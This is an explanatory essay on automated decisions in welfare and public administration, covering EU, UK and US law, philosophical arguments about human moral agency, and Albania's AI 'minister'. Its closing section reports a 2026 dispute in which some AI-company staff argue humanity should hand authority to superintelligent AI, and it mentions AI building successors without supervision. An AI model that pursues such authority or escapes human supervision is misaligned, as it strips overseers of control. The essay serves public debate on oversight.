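A caseworker who decided forty claims a week had to judge which excuses were believable, when a strict rule would be cruel, and how to tell someone bad news. After ten years of approving a model's recommendations instead, she may be worse at all three. If so, her office would be relying on her to spot unusual cases when she had become less able to do so.

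There is good evidence that other skills decline in this way. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on how automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken the operator's skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop.

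Direct evidence of moral deskilling is much harder to find. Green also cites research suggesting that automation can reduce operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. That is closer to Vallor's worry, but someone can feel less responsible for a decision without becoming worse at making it. The die-roll experiments do not test her claim either, because they measured people's choices on one occasion, not changes in their judgement over time. A proper test would follow two groups of caseworkers for several years, one using a model and one not, and then give both the same difficult files without any advice.

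Moral skill may also last longer than the ability to spot a growth on a screen, which doctors practise only at work. Caseworkers still deal with unfairness, excuses and other people's troubles at home. They are more likely to lose the specialised part of their judgement, such as knowing how a violent partner can leave someone without any paperwork. New recruits may be at greater risk than experienced staff, since anyone who joined after the office adopted the model might never have decided a claim alone.

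Vallor's argument also assumes that the old job taught people to judge well. Amsterdam's caseworkers had plenty of practice but were still biased, and the city found this out only when it tested its model. Practice improves judgement when people find out about their mistakes, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses someone may never hear from that person again, and so may never learn of the mistake.

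## What does the law require?

European law gives a claimant different rights depending on whether a human reviewer took part in the decision, regardless of whether the reviewer improved it. The main rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit clearly has legal effects.

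Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to automate a decision completely: a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A welfare office will normally need legal authorisation, because a benefit is not a contract and someone who depends on it can hardly refuse consent. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity, the office also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

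Germany's social code, for example, lets an authority issue a benefit decision entirely by machine if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. A claimant who wrote that she had moved three times to escape a violent partner would have a good argument that an official should read her file.

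### When a score counts as the decision

An office can try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the score and the letter, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. It explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and pointed out that lenders, not SCHUFA, decide whom to lend to.

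The judges held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision by calculating the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, now has to comply with Article 22. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke. So an office that breaks the rule is acting unlawfully even if no claimant has complained.

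It is still unclear how much a decision must rely on a model's output to count as relying on it "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A welfare office whose caseworkers overturn one flag in ten might argue that it relies on its model less than that. But those caseworkers could still let most of the model's mistakes through. The data protection authorities' guidelines contain a better test: whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

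### What explanation the claimant can get

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

The judges held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to get this result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh its interests against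 hers. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from the right in advance.

In the welfare office, this might produce a sentence such as "the model would not have flagged you if you had moved once in two years instead of three times". That would help the claimant find a mistake in her address record, but the court did not require the agency to defend its choice of factors.

The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a caseworker seriously reviews the flag and then stops the payment, the decision is a human one, and the claimant may lose her right to learn how the model contributed to it.

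### Can a government authorise whatever it likes?

A government with a majority in parliament can pass a law authorising automated decisions that Article 22 would otherwise prohibit, but a Dutch case shows that this power has limits. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, linked records from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A Dutch statute authorised the system and allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, including records of work, debts, housing and benefits. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued.

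In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The government also did not automatically tell people when the system had produced a risk report about them. The judges noted that the government had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which increased the danger of discrimination.

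Article 8 protects private life whether or not a person makes the final decision, so the court left open whether a risk report was itself a decision under Article 22. This makes human rights law useful against systems that only choose whom to investigate. The protection is slow, though, because somebody has to bring a case, and the Dutch childcare benefits model kept running while this case was before the court.

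### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 concerns individual decisions. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also regulates the systems themselves, and places the heaviest duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits.

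Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that use a listed system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people. Before a public body first uses most of these systems, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights and set out what it will do if something goes wrong.

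None of this requires a human to make each decision. The Act's closest rule requires two people, with some exceptions, to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. A welfare office could let the model suspend payments and still comply with Articles 14 and 26 if a well-trained supervisor watched for problems. Whether this was lawful would still depend on the GDPR.

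Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in some cases the GDPR does not cover. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, even if the decision is not solely automated. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The claimant whose caseworker reviewed the flag would therefore have a right to know what part the flag played.

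A provider can most easily avoid these duties by showing that its system is not high-risk. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. This exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, and a fraud score about a named claimant is almost certainly profiling, even if it is only used to sort files for a caseworker. The provider's stronger argument is that its model is not on the list at all, because choosing which claims to investigate is different from evaluating eligibility. That argument is much weaker if a flag suspends the payment.

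### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both the AI Act and the GDPR under the name "Digital Omnibus". By December 2026 only the changes to the AI Act had become law. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply.

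| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses on the list, including benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

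One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline guide that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a quality management standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The rule for older systems lengthens the delay. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Because the starting date has moved, systems introduced in 2026 and most of 2027 now count as older ones. A public office that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 can wait more than two and a half years to comply, while one that starts in January 2028 must comply immediately. Offices therefore have a reason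 to introduce systems before the duties begin.

The Omnibus did not change Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An office could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so there is nothing to explain. A claimant could reply that lawmakers postponed three sections of the Act and chose not to postpone this right. The claimant's reading fits what lawmakers did better, but she might have to go to court to establish it.

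The new law also relaxes the AI Act's requirement that organisations ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations must now take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems remains, but is postponed to December 2027. But the new law also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A city in Amsterdam's position could use such data to check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, though the law does not require it to.

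Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. But for someone whose benefit stops in 2027, having to wait for these protections makes a real difference.

### The unfinished changes to data protection

The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, which now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Its proposal would have described these decisions as allowed under certain conditions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a Council draft had dropped the attempt to weaken the article.

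A later draft from May by the Council of the EU (2026) kept the language of a right but clarified that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could also have made the decision. This would matter to someone applying for a loan or a phone contract, but very little to a benefit claimant, because the benefits office relies on a different exception.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). That should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 and the rulings on it stand.

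A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, has failed. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

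The EU's new Product Liability Directive only partly fills the gap. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a benefit that an office wrongly stopped. A claimant would usually do better to seek compensation from the office under the GDPR, if she could show that it had broken the rules and harmed her by doing so.

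### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, lift the old prohibition for most decisions. An organisation may now make a significant decision by machine alone if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A similar prohibition remains only for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

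The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling. Under this definition, a caseworker who merely clicks "approve" should not count as meaningfully involved. But a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to set a demanding standard or to declare that a quick look at the screen is enough.

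### The welfare office under both systems

The table shows how the EU and UK data protection rules would probably apply to a woman whose claim the model has flagged.

| What the office does | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspends her payment before anyone looks at the file | Unlawful unless a law authorises it with safeguards, which must include human review on request | Usually lawful, with human review on request; stricter rules if it uses her health data |
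| A caseworker approves the suspension after a glance at the flag | Probably the same, because the office draws strongly on the score | Probably the same, because her involvement is not meaningful |
| A caseworker phones her, studies the file and then decides | Article 22 does not apply, because she has had a human decision | The safeguards do not apply, for the same reason |
| The model only selects her file, and payments continue | Probably no right to human review at this stage | Probably no right to human review at this stage |

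The EU is the only place where a claimant can insist that a person decide before her payment stops, and even there she can't if a valid law authorises the office to automate the decision. In most other cases a person reviews the decision afterwards, if she asks. Under the GDPR an organisation normally has a month to respond to such a request, and two more in complicated cases. The woman from the housing estate could have lost her flat by then. National rules on appeals may protect her better, particularly if they continue her payments until someone has decided the appeal.

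American constitutional law has had a stronger rule about timing since 1970, when the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. The Court reasoned that someone who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. The person who decides must be impartial and give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. This rule would help a claimant whose welfare office wanted to end her benefits based on a software-generated score. Later cases have allowed less protection for some other benefits.

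### An international treaty and American rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that month, but it will bind only those that ratify it. It will take effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

When an AI system significantly affects human rights, countries that join the treaty must ensure that the people affected can get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". That phrase covers far more than "solely automated", so an office could not avoid this duty by adding a token reviewer. But the treaty lets each country choose how to meet its obligations, and it contains no general right to a human decision. For companies not acting on behalf of the state, governments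 may choose measures other than applying the treaty's main obligations directly.

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. Instead, the White House budget office issued instructions to federal agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

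An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct important operations. The memorandum governs how officials run their agencies, and citizens cannot easily enforce it in court. It also does not bind the states, so it would not have covered the formula Arkansas used to cut home care.

American courts have had to decide what constitutional fairness requires of risk scores. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when rejecting probation and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, that the scores were based on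 groups rather than on him, and that they improperly took account of his sex.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing scores must also include warnings for judges that the scoring method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest they may rate minority defendants unfairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

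The ruling keeps a judge answerable for the sentence, but it is hard to enforce. A judge can list independent reasons and still have been influenced by the score, perhaps without noticing. The judge receives warnings to be careful but no guidance on how much to discount a particular defendant's score, and neither she nor Loomis could examine the calculation to find out. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets would at least have let a court examine it.

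### Who has the duties

All these laws place duties on people and organisations. The GDPR binds the office and sometimes the scoring agency, the AI Act binds providers and deployers, and *Loomis* binds judges. No country appears to have made an AI system legally answerable for its own decisions. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Commission did not propose it, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but the announcement was a publicity event and did not make the robot liable for anything.

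By contrast, the American states of Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws don't settle whether a machine could be a moral agent, since philosophers still argue about whether companies, which are legal persons, are moral agents. But they do stop businesses from making their software a legal person that could be blamed in their place.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims case, the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal member understood this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called it a remarkable submission, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian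 dollars in damages.

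## Which decisions should stay with people, and how can institutions keep them there?

Existing laws mostly settle who must answer for a machine's decisions, but rarely which decisions a machine should not make at all. A welfare office, for example, raises payments in line with prices, picks files to check, suspends payments, accuses people of fraud, and chooses the threshold that determines how many innocent people it will investigate. Hardly anybody thinks a person should raise the payments by hand. There is a much better case for leaving the threshold to people, even though it looks like a technical setting.

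### What makes a decision worth reserving

The most obvious criterion is how much is at stake. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, such as a sentence of life in prison or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. But high stakes can also be a reason to automate. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, points out that when a decision could ruin someone's life, it matters more that we can hold somebody responsible, but avoiding mistakes also matters more. If a model makes fewer mistakes than people do, that advantage is most valuable in the most serious cases.

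So anyone who wants to reserve grave decisions for people needs a further reason, and Susienka finds one in the dignity of the person judged. She relies on what Stephen Darwall in 1977 called recognition respect, the respect we owe people just because they are moral agents. She thinks this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that may change someone's life. Whoever decides has to appreciate what the decision will do to that particular life, endorse it as their own judgement, and communicate it. A judge who reads out a sentence that a program chose is only reporting a result. Susienka thinks this wrongs the defendant even if the sentence is correct, so her complaint differs from the worry about responsibility gaps, which usually concerns mistakes. Her complaint applies most clearly where someone already has duties to the person judged, as judges and doctors do.

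This argument is persuasive about judges, but many human decisions fail the same test. A caseworker who spends five minutes on a file and follows the algorithm's red warning has not borne the weight of the decision. The argument therefore supports a right to a decision-maker with enough time and attention, which costs more to provide than a right to have any human decide.

An office can use a model's error rate to judge whether a flagged file is worth opening, so Susienka's further claim that probability gives no information about an individual case is too strong.

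Another criterion is whether anyone can undo the decision. An office can make up a late payment with interest, but it can't give the woman from the housing estate her old flat back once somebody else lives there. Whether a decision can be undone depends partly on how the office works, for instance on whether it keeps paying people during an investigation, and making a decision reversible is often easier than finding a wise person to make it.

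Finally, people disagree about some decisions because their values differ. For example, they disagree about how many innocent people an office may investigate to catch one wrong claim. A model can't be more accurate than people about that, so accuracy gives us no reason to delegate the choice. But this is mainly a reason for people to choose the rules, and software might still apply them.

The table applies these criteria to the hypothetical office. The last column is a proposal, and reasonable people could fill it in differently.

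| Decision | How grave? | Can the office undo it? | Are the values disputed? | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising payments in line with prices | Slightly | Yes | Not once parliament has chosen the formula | Software |
| Approving a claim that plainly meets the rules | Good for the claimant | Mostly | Rarely | Software |
| Picking files to check while payments continue | Moderately | Mostly | Yes, in the choice of threshold | Software, using an approved threshold |
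| Suspending a payment | Often very | Not if the claimant loses her home | Sometimes | A caseworker who has studied the file |
| Finding that someone committed fraud | Very | Only partly | Sometimes | Someone who has heard the claimant |
| Setting the threshold | Very, for some people | Only for future claimants | Yes | People whom voters can remove |

Susienka thinks public deliberation should settle which decisions carry a right to a human. She thinks people damage their own dignity when they hand over too many decisions. She takes from John Dewey the idea that democracy depends on citizens feeling "effective responsibility" for their society, and worries that they will lose this feeling if software infers their preferences from data and acts for them.

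### Less evil, or more agency?

Berber asks what we should do if machines really did make fewer morally wrong decisions than we do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody fully controls what learning systems decide, so people will tend not to feel responsible for it.
2. Moral decisions are stressful, so many people will be glad to hand them over.
3. Someone who merely accepts a system's recommendations exercises very little moral agency.
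4. If the systems make fewer mistakes, handing over these decisions will reduce the harm that people cause.
5. So we may have to choose between a world with less evil and one in which we remain moral agents.

Berber makes the choice as stark as possible by borrowing Anthony Beavers's imaginary machine, which always knows the right thing to do. The dilemma then resembles one in theology. Alvin Plantinga argued that God allows evil because preventing it would have meant denying people free will, which is more valuable. Anyone who wants people to keep making decisions, however much harm they do, seems to make a similar judgement about moral agency. One difference, Berber notes, is that people who had stopped acting as moral agents could change their minds.

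In the welfare office, however, claimants suffer the harm when a caseworker exercises her moral agency badly. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse 3% of claimants and a model would wrongly refuse 2%. Over 10,000 claims, keeping the caseworkers means wrongly refusing another 100 people. It would be hard to justify this to those people by saying that an official needed to exercise her moral judgement. If we keep the caseworkers, we should do so for reasons that claimants could accept, such as that they can question a caseworker, or that she may notice when a rule is cruel.

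Berber considers giving up moral agency, banning automated decisions, and a compromise in which a person has the final say. Giving up moral agency isn't as strange as it sounds, because we already let courts settle our disputes instead of taking justice into our own hands. But courts are made up of people who answer for their verdicts, so they are a precedent only for letting other people decide. A ban would avoid the problem but might stop us from saving lives. Berber finds the compromise attractive in theory but doubtful in practice, because the person may slow down urgent decisions and, like other reviewers, may find it safer to agree with the system.

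Berber would decide area by area whether to automate, perhaps accepting automation where it would save hundreds of lives and rejecting it where the only gain is profit. Most public decisions fall between these. Even one office may be too large an area for a single decision, since it can sensibly automate approvals and leave accusations of fraud to people. Berber also leaves open whether any benefit could outweigh the loss of human moral agency, but we may not need to answer that to decide who should suspend a payment.

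### Three rules for public bodies

Schmitz and Bryson worry less that automation will make officials passive than that institutions will let responsibility disappear. They call this danger an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat something as a moral agent. Suppose the office's assistant writes to claimants in the first person and apologises when it makes a mistake. The director announces that she has taken it offline, and the public feels the culprit has been punished, but nobody has explained why the office suspended those payments.

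Schmitz and Bryson think this can happen because people mistake switching a system off for punishing it, or because it seems to have a mind. Companies can encourage the second mistake through design and advertising. Ethics sinks are therefore the result of decisions that people make about software and institutions, and Schmitz and Bryson want us to regard an institution that allows them as negligent. They propose three rules:

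1. **Keep clear and just lines of human accountability.** Everyone who is responsible for a result needs both room to decide and something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose. The rule also covers work by vendors and consultants.
2. **Make sure people can verify that the system works.** They need not understand its insides, but they have to be able to tell whether its outputs are correct and appropriate.
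3. **Use AI only where it harms neither legitimacy nor stewardship.** Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out the laws that elected representatives pass. Stewardship means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term, whoever is in power.

The second rule is easy to follow for some tasks. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check by reading them. Schmitz and Bryson think that such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy where people can read both the laws that go in and the results that come out. But a caseworker who reads "this claim is probably wrong" can't tell whether that is true without investigating the claim. If the office investigated a random hundred flagged claims, it would learn how often the model is right. That would justify using the flags to choose which files to investigate, but not to suspend payments.

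The third rule covers dangers that a test of accuracy would miss. A vendor might go bankrupt or lose interest in its product, and an office that could no longer work without the product would be easy to blackmail. Schmitz and Bryson also worry that a more efficient bureaucracy would serve a government with evil aims more efficiently. They suggest testing in advance whether such a government could quickly turn the system against the constitution. They think public bodies are usually inefficient enough to become more efficient without becoming less able to resist bad orders. That may be true, but the ability to resist is much harder to measure than the number of claims an office handles per day, so it could decline without anyone noticing.

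### Why officials should not all be alike

Much of this ability to resist comes from differences between officials. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued in 2017 that officials' differing moral dispositions extend, correct and complement one another. One caseworker may be quick to see hardship, another may be quick to see fraud, and a third may care most about treating everybody the same, so each will miss things that the others notice. Some will also question an instruction that the rest accept, or report it to someone outside the office.

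An older argument for giving officials discretion is that no rulebook can cover every case. A sufficiently capable machine might overcome that problem. Zacka's argument would still apply to such a machine, because it would handle every case with the same disposition.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh made this worry explicit in 2023. Schmitz and Bryson report that she compares AI systems to the "indifferent" official, one of the types Zacka describes, and argues that using systems with the same disposition everywhere would endanger the variety he values. Schmitz and Bryson think even this may be too optimistic, since a system might favour the interests of the company that provides it. They also object to imagining the software as a staff of identical officials, because in practice there are fewer people, and those who remain may have less freedom to act and too little time to cope with a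 crisis.

Appeals can correct fewer mistakes when the same model makes both decisions. Suppose a caseworker overlooks a good excuse 20% of the time, and so does the official who hears the appeal. If their mistakes are independent, a claimant with a good excuse who appeals every refusal will lose both times in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If a fixed model with the same error rate makes both decisions from the same file, it will repeat its mistakes, and the claimant will lose both times in 20% of cases. Real officials share training and prejudices, so their figure would be somewhere in between. Still, the difference is a good reason to keep a model used for first decisions out of appeals.

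Differences in officials' dispositions also harm people. An asylum seeker whose judge admits 5% of applicants would gladly accept a uniform rule instead, and the dispositions of Dutch tax officials included contempt for families with Caribbean roots. Zacka's argument is therefore better as a defence of having different people in a position to object to a rule than as a defence of different results for similar cases. Those people also need someone who will listen. Australian government lawyers doubted in 2014 that Robodebt was lawful, but their doubts did not reach the cabinet.

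### Which tools have worked?

Reformers have proposed many ways to keep people in charge of public algorithms. The Australian, American and Dutch cases provide some evidence about these proposals, but there are too few cases to show how often each one succeeds.

An appeal to a person who can reverse the decision has the clearest record of helping individuals, but rulings against Robodebt debts helped only the people who had appealed. If 1% of the 433,000 people affected had appealed and won, the other 428,670 would still have had their debts. A ruling against a method should therefore oblige the office either to stop using it or to defend it in a higher court. Payments and services also need to continue during an appeal, because a person who loses them may come to harm before she wins. Arkansas ended one woman's home care on the day it received her appeal. Appeals also depend on the judges,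 and for years the Dutch courts upheld the policy of reclaiming the whole childcare benefit.

Requiring a legislature's approval could have exposed Robodebt's flaws before it began, because the opposition could have asked in debate how averaging would affect people with irregular incomes. But the Dutch parliament passed a benefits law with no general hardship clause, and Dutch law also authorised SyRI, a fraud detection system that a court later stopped. A vote is more likely to help if legislators see the threshold for flagging people and the number expected to be flagged wrongly. Making the approval expire after a few years might also help, because the government would have to report the actual figures to renew it.

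Audits work better when the auditor can demand documents. An official misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and the Royal Commission uncovered the documents only after the scheme had ended. Amsterdam voluntarily gave outside journalists its code and results, so the public knows in detail how its model failed. A government with more to hide is unlikely to share this material unless the law requires it.

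None of this shows whether a written impact assessment, which EU law will require for many public systems from December 2027, would have prevented these harms. Amsterdam's experience suggests that people can predict only so much before a system is in use, since bias that had mostly disappeared in tests came back in a different form in the pilot. So an assessment should probably lead to a small trial, with a named person who will decide at the end whether to stop. In Amsterdam, the person with that role decided to stop.

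Public registers look weaker, since Amsterdam's still describes its abandoned model as fairer than the staff. An entry can at least tell journalists and claimants that a system exists, but it would be much more useful if it had to include test results and, for abandoned systems, the reason they were dropped.

A citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot might be a good way to set thresholds and aims. Its members would not need to know how a model works to discuss how many needless investigations are acceptable to catch one wrong claim. These cases did not test that idea. The closest example was Amsterdam's Participation Council, which influenced the choice of variables but could not stop the project. Advisers may improve a system's details without influencing whether the government builds it. An assembly would probably need at least a right to a public answer from the people who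 can stop a project.

On this evidence, a government with limited money should first fund appeals that suspend the decision and trials that somebody is prepared to end, then auditors with legal powers. A register is cheap enough to add, but it's a poor substitute for any of these.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has appointed a machine to its government, at least in name. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister for artificial intelligence in September 2025 and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". A week later Diella addressed parliament from a screen and, according to DW, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their tables, and the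 session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025).

Rama is formally responsible for Diella. The Tirana Times reports that the president's decree appointing him also gave him direct responsibility for the new minister. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* quotes wording that covers both its "creation and operation". In an interview reported in Euronews Albania's *Rama*, Rama said that Diella is his responsibility.

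Like the decree, the first lawsuit does not treat Diella as something that could be held responsible. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing Rama, the council of ministers, a private company and the government's information agency for a million euros in damages. She says she agreed to the use of her face and voice only for the chatbot. The government says her claim has no basis.

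Diella's case doesn't yet show what would happen if a machine awarded a contract to the wrong company. Shehu quotes an IT expert who said in February 2026 that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, although it had said Diella's decisions would be open to audit. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) still put the word "minister" in quotation marks when referring to Diella.

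If Diella starts judging tenders, it will be harder to hold Rama responsible in practice, because he can't personally explain thousands of decisions to companies that want to know why they lost. Under Schmitz and Bryson's rules, each tender would need an official who could check the recommendation, had the power to reject it, and would face some consequence for approving a bad one. Albania would then have a procurement office that uses new software, and calling that software a minister would only add a risk that people blame it instead of the officials.

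An AI minister that can't take bribes offers little protection against corruption if the people who maintain it can be bribed. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, though Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but IntelliNews reported in August that nobody had been indicted and that the investigation was continuing.

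### Ceding decisions to superintelligence

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of power, to superintelligent systems that would far surpass human abilities. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational, or even unethical. They make a similar argument about self-driving cars, that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

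Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

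Others rejected the idea of handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay" with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Critics told Mills that giving up some decisions would lead us gradually towards giving up free will.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even with the latter, he thought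 companies might need to slow down or stop if, for instance, AI was building its own successors without enough supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

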